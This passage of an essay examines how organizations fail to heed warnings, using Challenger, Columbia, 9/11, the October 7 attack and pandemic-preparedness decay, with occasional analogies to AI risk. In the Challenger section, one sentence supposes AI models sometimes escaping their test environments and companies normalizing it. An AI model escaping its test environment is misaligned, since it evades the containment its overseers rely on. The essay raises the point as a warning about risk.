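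Lund recommended not launching if the rings were colder than 53°F, their temperature on the January 1985 flight. According to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" by this advice but that he would not launch against it. Mulloy reportedly asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He later said the quotation was out of context, and that he had been objecting to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

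Somebody pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that much more had passed at 53°F, but he could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then approved the launch. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

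Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. He said Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and the company could not.

The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the argument. Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager, at about 11:30 p.m. to warn him that storms might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings because he considered that matter settled.

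### The flights that managers left off the chart

To judge whether cold mattered, the managers looked only at past flights with damage. Seven flights had damage in the joints between booster segments, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and these showed no clear trend. Their mistake was to leave out the undamaged flights, which hid the relationship between temperature and damage. Inspectors had examined the boosters from 23 flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above.

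If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.4%.

This slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data. Still, the full record pointed clearly to the cold.

In a 1989 reanalysis, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the joint's temperature at launch (introduction reprinted in Cherry's teaching note, *Challenger*). Waiting until the joint reached 60°F would have cut that chance to about 2%. These figures are uncertain because no shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the statisticians had to extend the trend another 22 degrees. In *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) call this extrapolation the crux of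 the problem.

Under the threshold rule, NASA needed only rough estimates to justify a short delay. If it had valued the shuttle and its crew at only $2 billion, cutting the risk by 11 percentage points would have been worth $220 million, far more than the delay was likely to cost.

The 13% estimate also shows why the burden of proof mattered. A 13% chance of disaster was more than enough to stop the launch if Thiokol had to prove that the joint was safe. But if it had to prove that the joint would fail, it was bound to lose the argument, because the joint would probably hold.

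Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, later argued that a chart of all the flights would have stopped the launch, and blamed the engineers for not drawing one. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) reply that the engineers did not have the temperatures for all the earlier flights, although they had tried to get them. They add that Tufte's chart mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures, which can differ widely. On the January 1985 flight, the air was 64°F and the rings were about 53°F. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the point about the missing data is a good one. The missing data does not excuse NASA and Thiokol, which had a year after that flight to put the figures together.

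### How a safe landing became evidence

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. Their answers, which he reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

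The 24 flights before Challenger could not show who was right. All 24 would almost certainly succeed if the risk was 1 in 100,000, but there was also a 79% chance that they would all succeed if it was 1 in 100 (0.99²⁴). The damaged rings were more informative, because they showed that the joint was not working as its designers intended.

Managers instead treated the damage as reassuring. They argued that gas had eaten only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, which gave them "a safety factor of three." Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The crack shows that the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

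Vaughan found that NASA repeated the same sequence of steps before flight after flight:

1. A test or inspection produces a sign of danger.
2. Officials formally recognize that the risk is greater than they thought.
3. Engineers analyze the evidence.
4. Officials accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and comes back.

The safe return then becomes evidence at the next review. In 1981, engineers compared a scorched ring with a design that allowed no scorching, but by 1985 they were comparing newly scorched rings with earlier ones, and the damage looked ordinary. Each decision differed only slightly from the one before, so nobody ever had to decide whether to fly with seals that burned. An AI company could reason the same way if its models sometimes escaped their test environments without doing harm.

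*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, describes a second part of Vaughan's explanation. She calls it "structural secrecy," meaning that an organization's layers keep information from the people who need it. After the January 1985 flight, Marshall's managers saw an 18-page analysis that mentioned the cold, but the one-page version for headquarters did not. By then the booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly, so it did not log the damage in the system that would have alerted Aldrich.

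Feynman found the same pattern in the shuttle's main engines. NASA had originally certified them for half as long as test engines had run without failing. After cracks appeared in some turbine blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. Officials then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, which made the cracks a maintenance problem.

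### A mistake or a gamble?

Vaughan concluded that the managers made an honest mistake while following NASA's rules. The rival explanation is that they knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead to protect the schedule and Thiokol's contract.

There is evidence for the second view. High winds had already postponed the launch that day. Boisjoly had warned his managers six months earlier that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice "in order to accommodate a major customer." Marshall also failed to tell Aldrich's office about the launch constraint, which the rules required it to do.

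But it would have been strange to gamble knowingly. Robison and his coauthors quote Hardy's remark that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk "for a few hours of schedule." Hardy had an interest in saying so, but he was right about the incentives, since the accident grounded the shuttle for 32 months.

The engineers' testimony partly supports Vaughan. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying in normal temperatures, because tests suggested that the second ring would hold during the first moments of ignition. Thiokol, not only NASA, had repeatedly recommended accepting the damage. The claim that NASA reversed the burden of proof is also disputed. Russell, who was also on the call, remembered the discussion as much like an ordinary review of whether a shuttle was ready to fly.

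Normalization explains the years from 1981 to 1985 well. It is a less convincing explanation for the night before the launch, because by then Thiokol's engineers had stopped accepting the risk and were saying so. Habit probably explains why NASA's managers found the engineers so hard to believe. Pressure from NASA, their customer, better explains why Thiokol's managers gave way just after Hardy had said he would not launch without their agreement.

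### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, and no booster destroyed a shuttle again. But on February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing.

NASA had designed the tank not to shed foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam may have come off on every mission, and that it came off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights with usable pictures. NASA did not fully understand why the foam came off, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. Because shuttles kept returning safely after foam strikes, managers came to treat the strikes, like the cracked turbine blades, as a maintenance problem.

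Engineers who had seen the strike on film asked for satellite or ground-based pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit. Managers turned them down, according to bad.technology's *Columbia Breaks Apart on Re-entry*. The head of the team running the mission looked for someone who would say the pictures were formally required and found nobody. Once again, engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger, and this time they needed the pictures to do it. The pictures might not have saved the crew, since a rescue by another shuttle would have been rushed and risky, but asking for them would have taken very little effort.

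The Columbia investigators concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam," and they saw repeated parallels with Challenger, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. These findings do not independently support Vaughan's theory, because she wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents. The record of foam strikes is more persuasive, because it shows the same sequence of damage, safe return and acceptance in a different part of the shuttle, 17 years after Challenger.

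### Habit, fear and their remedies

People can fail to act on a warning because they are used to the danger, or because they are afraid to report it. Before Challenger, fear seems to have been the smaller problem, since Boisjoly and Ebeling wrote blunt memos and kept their jobs. The clearest case of punishment came after the accident. The Online Ethics Center recounts that Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had argued against the launch and then told the Commission about the conference call. Thiokol took away much of his authority and restored it only after members of Congress threatened the company's NASA contracts.

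Protected reporting helps people who are afraid to speak up, by letting them raise concerns confidentially and shielding them from retaliation. It might have helped Ebeling, who thought Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the joint. When asked whether he had said so at the time, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Protected reporting would have made little difference to the 1984 reviews, because everyone there already knew about the damage.

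To avoid getting used to danger, an organization needs someone who keeps comparing the equipment with the original standard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to control the safety standards and decide every request to waive them. Such a group could have refused to waive the fail-safe rule in 1983. But it has to be independent in practice. NASA had set up a new safety office after Challenger, but the office relied on the shuttle program for much of its money, and the board criticized the "silence" of the program's safety staff about foam.

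Neither remedy would have guaranteed that Aldrich heard about the argument the night before launch. For that, NASA needed a rule that any serious objection must reach whoever makes the final decision, even if managers lower down think they have resolved it.

An independent group can get used to danger too, unless it decides in advance how much damage will stop the flights. The swine flu advisers left a similar question unanswered in 1976. For the shuttle, the strictest limit would have grounded it after any damage to a ring until engineers could explain and prevent the damage. That would have stopped the program in November 1981, after its second flight. The next 22 flights all came home safely, so NASA would have struggled to persuade anyone that the delay had been worth it.

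## September 11 and October 7: threats that had no precedent

On September 11, 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda, the terrorist group led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. On October 7, 2023, thousands of fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke into southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

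NASA's managers had stopped worrying about burned seals because they had seen so many. Before September 11 and October 7, officials instead suffered a failure of imagination, which means they discounted a threat because nothing like it had happened before.

### What the 9/11 Commission found

The phrase "failure of imagination" became famous through the 9/11 Commission. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the commission's 2004 report, lists four kinds of failure: imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The commission considered imagination the most important and explained, "We do not believe leaders understood the gravity of the threat" (quoted in PBS News Hour's *Final 9/11 Report Cites Need for One Intelligence Chief*, 2004).

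The claim that the threat had no precedent is mainly about scale. Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, wrote to the national security adviser to ask whether the government thought al-Qaeda was "a big deal." Even he asked her to picture hundreds of dead Americans, not thousands.

The method was less of a surprise, because people had imagined using aircraft as weapons several times before. Algerians who hijacked an airliner in 1994 may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995, a captured bomb plotter told police in the Philippines that he had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998, American intelligence heard, but could not confirm, that some Libyans wanted to fly a plane into the World Trade Center. The same year, Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists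 filled a Learjet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighter jets, but would need instructions from the president and had no procedure for getting them.

Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among al-Qaeda's options in 1999. They thought it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. For an exercise mainly about a war in Korea, military planners proposed a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would hit the Pentagon. They dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from the main subject.

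Nobody took these ideas further. After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks. Analysts work out how an enemy might strike, list the signs that would come first, look for those signs, and prepare defenses. The Commission concluded that such methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried." It believed that anyone who had imagined planning the attack for al-Qaeda would soon have seen that the hard part was finding a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been on the list of signs. In July 2001, an FBI report described possible terrorists taking aircraft training in Arizona, and in August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's director received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly," but it led to no warning.

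### Was imagination the real problem?

Some critics think organization mattered more. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart blamed the structure, culture and incentives of the CIA and FBI, which had not adapted to terrorism after the Cold War.

Much of the Commission's own evidence supports her, because it describes failures that agencies could have avoided without imagining a plane hitting a tower. The acting head of the FBI did not learn of Moussaoui's arrest until September 11. In January 2000, the CIA followed two of the future hijackers to Malaysia and lost them in Bangkok. Nobody asked the FBI or the immigration service to look out for them, and the two men flew to Los Angeles. The National Security Agency could have found one man's full name in its own database, but it waited for somebody to ask.

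Priorities mattered too. Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the Commission they had understood that bin Laden was dangerous, but officials in both administrations regarded invading Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda was based, as practically inconceivable. The Commission thought stronger measures must have seemed out of proportion to the threat.

These explanations partly overlap, because an agency that expects 20 deaths every couple of years has little reason to reorganize itself. Lack of imagination meant that nobody was looking for the clues, and bad organization kept people from connecting the ones they had. Fixing either problem might not have prevented the attacks. The Commission doubted that a watchlist alone would have stopped them, since al-Qaeda replaced some men who could not enter the country. Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the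 government had adopted it at once.

### The plan that Israel already had

Israel had much better evidence in 2023. More than a year before the attack, its military intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages, which it code-named Jericho Wall. *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*, a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that Hamas planned to fire a barrage of rockets, use drones to knock out the cameras and automated guns on the border, break through the wall at 60 points, and overrun the headquarters of the Gaza Division, the army unit that guarded the border. Hamas did most of this on October 7.

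The plan gave no date, and the Gaza Division could not tell whether Hamas had fully adopted it. On July 6, 2023, an experienced analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, emailed colleagues about a Hamas exercise that matched the plan. Dozens of commandos had rehearsed shooting down aircraft, seizing a kibbutz and a military training base, and killing all the cadets. They had also used the Quran verse that opens the plan.

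A colonel in the Gaza Division praised her analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and wrote, "In short, let's wait patiently." She replied that a scenario that "seemed imaginary" had hurt Israel 50 years earlier, when Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise. Some colleagues took her side. But none of the emails predicted an imminent war, and she did not dispute the general belief that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, did not want one.

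The Israeli army's border observers, most of them young female conscripts, watched Gaza through cameras. They reported that Hamas was practicing attacks on replicas of a tank and of border posts, flying drones along the fence every day, and sending men with maps to study it. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) collects press accounts of how superiors responded. Superiors told one observer that the men at the fence were farmers. A senior commander threatened another observer with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense." On October 7, Hamas killed or captured most of the observers at the border.

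Sexism may have been part of why officers dismissed the warnings. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, warn against giving it too much weight, because officers also dismissed Jericho Wall, which came from Hamas. The Cassandra problem explains some of this failure, but warners with more standing might not have fared much better.

The last chance to act came a few hours before the attack, when Israeli intelligence noticed that dozens of Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, later admitted that its agents had dismissed this because a similar number had done so at the same time a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2025). But the earlier activation may also have been preparation for an attack, since Ynetnews reports that Hamas first planned to invade during the Jewish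 holidays in the fall of 2022 and then postponed. Shin Bet did send a team south, but it was too small to matter. The army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, discussed the SIM cards with other commanders that night. Although he had previously run military intelligence, he first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks after the war began, according to Ynetnews.

### What the inquiries concluded

In February 2025, the army published its own inquiry and admitted a "complete failure." Euronews (2025) reported that the army had misread Hamas's intentions, underestimated its strength and been wholly unprepared for a surprise attack. According to JNS, intelligence officers had dismissed Jericho Wall as unrealistic, and after 11 days of fighting in May 2021 the army believed that Hamas was deterred. The inquiry found that Hamas had in fact considered carrying out Jericho Wall that same month (DW gives the plan's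 history from 2014). Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) adds that Hamas had deliberately encouraged the belief that it wanted calm, and that Israeli intelligence had lost much of its knowledge of its enemy's language, religion and history.

A panel of former senior officers led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries. It concluded in November 2025 that the surprise did not come from "a lack of information—quite the opposite," as JNS quotes it. The panel also found many of the inquiries inadequate. Fabian reports in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel* that none of them had examined how the army handled Jericho Wall. The new chief of staff gave another retired general, Roni Numa, two months to find out. Numa was still investigating in July 2026, Israel National News reported.

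Israel has had no independent state inquiry into the October 7 attack. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has rejected one as biased, and critics fear that evidence will disappear the longer Israel waits (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*). Most of what is known therefore comes from leakers and from organizations investigating themselves, and both have reasons to shift blame.

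As with September 11, some analysts mainly blame priorities for the failure on October 7. Jones and Pinfold argue that the intelligence agencies deferred to assumptions set by the prime minister's office. Hanauer and Connell describe how Israel moved resources from Gaza toward Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. In 2021, Unit 8200 stopped collecting intelligence on Gaza at night and on weekends. These choices made Hamas harder to watch, but they cannot explain why officers disbelieved a Hamas attack plan they already had.

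### Not imagining and not believing

Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, called October 7 a failure of imagination like September 11. A failure of imagination can mean that nobody conceived of an attack, so nobody looked for signs of it or warned of it. It can also mean that people conceived of the attack but thought it impossible, in which case they may explain away even an excellent warning.

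The officers who dismissed Jericho Wall had a detailed description of the attack but did not believe it. Before September 11, American officials had only partly imagined the threat. A few had conceived of suicide hijackings but had not worked out how one might happen, and the country's leaders had not conceived of thousands of deaths. Failures of belief and imagination can also occur together in one organization. In Israel's army, the Gaza specialists disbelieved the plan, and the chief of staff had never heard of it.

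There were reasons to doubt that Hamas would carry out its plan. Armies write plans they never use, and Hamas had written earlier versions of this one. It had also negotiated for permits that let Gazans work in Israel, which suggested that it had something to lose. The producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television thriller, had rejected as implausible a script in which Hamas stormed the fence.

Officers had to judge both whether Hamas could carry out the plan and whether it wanted to. Suppose they thought there was a 20% chance that it could, and a 10% chance that it would try if it could, making the chance of an attack 2%. If the July exercise convinces them that Hamas is 80% likely to be capable, the chance of an attack rises to 8%. For an attack that would kill 1,000 people, the expected death toll is then 80, which would justify some reinforcements under the threshold rule. Many officers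 missed this because they expected only a few dozen fighters to invade, and so underestimated the loss as well as the probability. They also judged capability and intent separately, although a group that keeps rehearsing an invasion probably has some interest in carrying one out.

### Why people discount what has never happened

A simple way to estimate the chance of something is to count how often it has happened. For a threat that has not appeared in 50 years, this gives 0 out of 50, or no chance at all, which is clearly too low. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better rule in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened in *k* of the last *n* years, the chance that it happens next year is

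(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With *k* = 0 and *n* = 50, the probability is 1/52, or about 1.9%, and the chance of at least one such event in the next ten years is 16%. Even with no other information, 50 years without such an event should reassure us much less than they do.

The rule of succession, as mathematicians call it, assumes that the yearly chance is constant and that every possible value was equally likely at the start, and it ignores anything known about causes. Suppose an Israeli officer starts at 1.9%, or odds of 1 to 51, and then learns that Hamas has written an invasion plan and is rehearsing it. If such evidence is 20 times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary year, the odds become 20 to 51, a chance of 28%. If Hamas often writes and rehearses plans it never uses, the evidence might be only three times as likely, which makes the chance about 6%. The officers who dismissed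 Jericho Wall were in effect choosing the lower figure, a defensible choice that still gave them no grounds for treating the chance as zero.

The rule also misleads when the danger is growing. Israel's defense ministry estimated in 2016 that Hamas had added 6,000 fighters in two years, so the quiet years of the 1990s were a poor guide to what it could do in 2023. Likewise, a long record without an AI catastrophe is weak reassurance because the newest systems can do things earlier ones could not.

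Whether a threat has a precedent also depends on how people describe it. No one had flown a hijacked airliner into an American skyscraper, but al-Qaeda had already used trucks and a boat for suicide attacks, and the Commission thought using a plane was a short step from there. Israel had never faced a mass invasion from Gaza, but it had suffered a surprise attack in 1973. Counting the 1973 attack as one event in 50 years doubles Laplace's estimate to 3.8%.

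People rarely do such sums. They tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first for most of the letters, because words that begin with a letter such as K are easier to think of than words that have it third.

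People have no examples of an unprecedented attack to recall, but they can recall many recent attacks of other kinds. Israeli forces concentrated on tunnels after Hamas used them in the 2014 war, then on rockets after Hamas fired 4,300 of them in 11 days in 2021. Hanauer and Connell report that this left only three people in the Gaza Division studying Hamas's ground forces. Relying on remembered examples can also exaggerate a danger, as it did in 1976, when memories of the 1918 flu made a remote risk seem more likely than it was.

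Attachment to a theory does the most damage when the evidence against it is good. Before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence was convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had a stronger air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Officers interpreted the Egyptian buildup to fit this view, which Israelis call the *conceptzia*, or concept. By 2023 they had another one, that Hamas was too weak to invade and preferred to govern. Officers explained Hamas's drills as a way to keep up morale, and its invasion plan as an aspiration.

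Each explanation was plausible on its own, which made the theory hard to overturn. Suppose the chance of an attack starts at 1.9% and five independent reports each double the odds. No single report raises the chance above 4%, so an officer who considers them one at a time can dismiss all five. Together, they multiply the odds by 32 and raise the chance to 39%. Several of the real reports described the same drills, so their combined effect should have been smaller. But a week before the attack, intelligence officers told Israel's leaders that Hamas was deterred and mentioned neither the plan nor the warnings from Unit 8200 and the observers.

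### Red teams and devil's advocates

A red team plays the enemy and looks for ways to win. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view. Red teams are mainly useful when nobody has thought of a threat, and devil's advocates when people have thought of it but do not believe it.

Israeli military intelligence had a devil's advocate unit, created after the 1973 war to challenge prevailing assessments. Its head argued in writing on September 21 and 26, 2023, that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He repeated this in a speech at an intelligence meeting and in a presentation to the head of military intelligence on September 27. Nobody appears to have acted on it. By then the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, but Hanauer and Connell doubt that more staff would have persuaded anyone. They think the unit's isolation helped it think independently but also made it easy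 to ignore. Nobody has published how often its earlier warnings were wrong, so it is hard to say how much attention this one deserved.

People may also discount a devil's advocate because disagreeing is his job. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that sincere dissenters led groups to think more originally than people assigned to disagree. Israel had sincere dissenters in the Unit 8200 analyst and the observers, so protecting them might have helped more than appointing another official skeptic.

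Red teams can find threats that planners miss, but their employers can overrule them. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American war game, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet with missiles and small boats. The organizers refloated the ships and then restricted what he could do. Hanauer and Connell cite a RAND study in which intelligence reports that used structured methods to challenge assumptions covered a wider range of outcomes. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the reports were right more often.

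Israel could also have run a war game, as Hanauer and Connell suggest, to test whether Hamas could carry out Jericho Wall. Officers could then have listed the signs that the plan was under way and decided how many would be enough to send reinforcements to the border, without first having to agree on Sinwar's intentions. According to Hanauer and Connell, nobody ordered analysts to watch for such signs.

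If such a rule had triggered an alert over the SIM cards in the fall of 2022, soldiers would have spent the holidays at the fence and seen no attack. Commanders would probably have called it a false alarm and been slower to respond a year later.

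## Pandemic preparedness since COVID-19: how attention and capacity decay after a crisis

Israeli officers discounted a mass invasion from Gaza partly because they had never seen one. After 2020, no government could discount a pandemic for that reason. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that COVID-19 led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years, and political leaders promised to be ready for the next pandemic. Keeping up such efforts is the last of the six steps from warning to action. It fails when preparedness decays, meaning that attention, money and capacity decline after a crisis passes. People who doubt that an AI disaster would lead to lasting safeguards often cite the decline that followed COVID-19.

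### What became of the promises

In December 2022, Congress ordered the White House to set up an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to coordinate the agencies that deal with outbreaks. The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Nikki Romanik, who helped to lead it, put the figure above 20 in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. Six remained when Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025, and all had left by the end of June. The office then had no staff for a year, although the law still required it to exist.

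In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the White House put one official, Sara Brenner, in charge of the office. A former official told NOTUS that nobody could run it "as an army of one." Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has since also made Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*.

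Vaccine research lost money too. In 2023, the Biden administration launched Project NextGen, a $5 billion effort to develop better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. In 2025, the Trump administration canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Vaccines of this type were the first ready in 2020. The administration put a similar sum into an older method that uses whole killed viruses. Staff at the government's infectious disease institute received orders to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. The CDC, which tracks outbreaks, has lost as much as a third of its staff (WBUR's *Inside a diminished CDC as it confronts Ebola* (2026)).

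The main international promise, the Pandemic Agreement, is unfinished. The WHO's members adopted it on May 20, 2025, but postponed an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made using them. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until they settle the annex. They missed their first deadline, and in November 2026 they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). A smaller reform, new international health rules that let the WHO declare a "pandemic emergency," came into force in September 2025, though the United States rejected them.

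The Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks, has grown since the G20 group of large economies set it up in 2022. By June 2026, 28 contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion, and the fund had granted $1.4 billion to 67 projects in 128 countries, according to its factsheet (Pandemic Fund, 2026). In the fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026), its board reports that more than 140,000 health workers have been trained to spot the early signs of an outbreak.

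These sums are still small compared with the need. In 2022, the WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The fund's grants in its first three rounds total less than a seventh of one year's need. The fund says these grants brought in another $10.1 billion from governments and other donors, but some of that money might have been spent anyway. The United States promised the fund up to $667 million through 2026 if Congress approved (U.S. Treasury's *United States Announces Up to $667 Million Planned Contribution* (2024)). Health Policy Watch reported that Congress provided $615.6 million for all global health security for 2026, about 12% less than the year before.

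In February 2026, the WHO answered "yes and no" when asked whether the world was better prepared than before COVID-19 (WHO's *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm* (2026)). The WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018 to track readiness, and its mandate ends in 2026. The board was more pessimistic than the WHO and concluded that the world was not safer (GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026)). After mpox broke out, vaccines took almost two years to reach the affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19. The board is not a neutral judge, because it wants more money for preparedness, but those delays are hard to dispute.

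### Money for the emergency

The 2026 Ebola outbreak tested how much response capacity the United States still had. Laboratories confirmed the first cases on May 15, and by July 25 there had been 3,200 cases and 1,405 deaths. *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (Michaud and Kates, 2026) found that the United States responded as quickly as it had to the two previous large outbreaks. The CDC activated its emergency center much faster, two days after the first confirmed cases, compared with 110 days in 2014 and ten months in 2018. Within two months, the government had pledged $375 million.

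This is a fair objection to judging preparedness by counting staff and committees. An international index ranked the United States first for health security in 2019, and COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans. But the comparison measures only the response after an outbreak has begun. The US Agency for International Development, which led the two earlier responses, no longer exists, and the United States has left the WHO.

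In June 2026, the White House asked Congress for $1.4 billion in emergency money for this one outbreak, as much as the Pandemic Fund had granted in total over three rounds to prepare 128 countries. Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward relief spending but not preparedness spending, and governments' behavior in 2026 is consistent with that finding.

Some of what governments built after the 2014 Ebola outbreak lasted. Researchers tested a vaccine in West Africa in 2015, and when Ebola broke out in Congo in 2018, health workers gave it to more than 236,000 people. The United States paid for part of its response to the Congo outbreak with unspent money that Congress had provided in 2014. Other preparations disappeared quickly. In May 2018, less than two years before COVID-19, the White House disbanded the global health security team it had set up after the West African outbreak. When Ebola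 returned in 2026, it was a different species of the virus, for which there was no vaccine.

### How long attention lasts

The economist Anthony Downs described how public interest rises and falls in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*. He divided the process into five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, and they become enthusiastic about solving it.
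3. They learn how much a solution would cost, and that some people benefit from the problem.
4. Interest falls as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though the programs created in the second stage usually survive and do some good.

Downs offered no measurements of the cycle, and his last stage looks optimistic given what happened to the White House office. He thought the cycle mainly affected problems that hurt a minority at any given time. COVID-19 does not fit that description, because it disrupted almost everyone's life, but preparedness is about a future pandemic, which is not hurting anybody yet.

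Flood insurance provides better evidence that protection fades. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher tracked flood insurance policies in thousands of American communities from 1990 to 2007. In communities hit by a large flood, the number of insured households rose by about 9% by the following year. It then declined steadily and returned to its old level after about nine years, although the danger remained. The increase was about a third as large in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, so news coverage seems to have mattered as well as damage.

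The pattern best fitted a model in which people learn from floods but give less weight to older ones, or never hear of them because they moved in later. An agency can forget in the same way when experienced staff leave. But the study is about homeowners, and part of the rise in insurance may not reflect memory, because the government requires many people who receive flood aid to buy it.

### The arithmetic of decay

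Suppose that preparedness is at full strength after a crisis and then halves every *h* years. If the next crisis comes after *T* years, the share that remains is

2^(−*T*/*h*).

If preparedness has a half-life of *h* = 3 years, it halves four times in *T* = 12 years, and one-sixteenth remains. Gallagher's result roughly fits the same half-life, since a 9% rise would shrink to about 1% after nine years, which is hard to distinguish from no rise.

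| Half-life | Left after 6 years | Left after 12 years | Left after 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 6 years | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 12 years | 71% | 50% | 25% |

If crises come at random, once every 12 years on average, and preparedness has a three-year half-life, then on average about 27% of it is left when the next crisis comes. Crises that come soon after the last one raise this average, but there is a 37% chance that the next crisis comes more than 12 years later, when less than a sixteenth is left.

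Real programs rarely shrink this smoothly. The White House office, for example, went from six people to none in about five months. The model works better as an average over many programs, each of which might close in any year. If each has a 79% chance of surviving each year, about half will have closed after three years.

Some decay is also sensible under the threshold rule, since nobody needs to keep every testing site from 2021 open. But attention fades for reasons unrelated to the risk.

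### Making preparedness last

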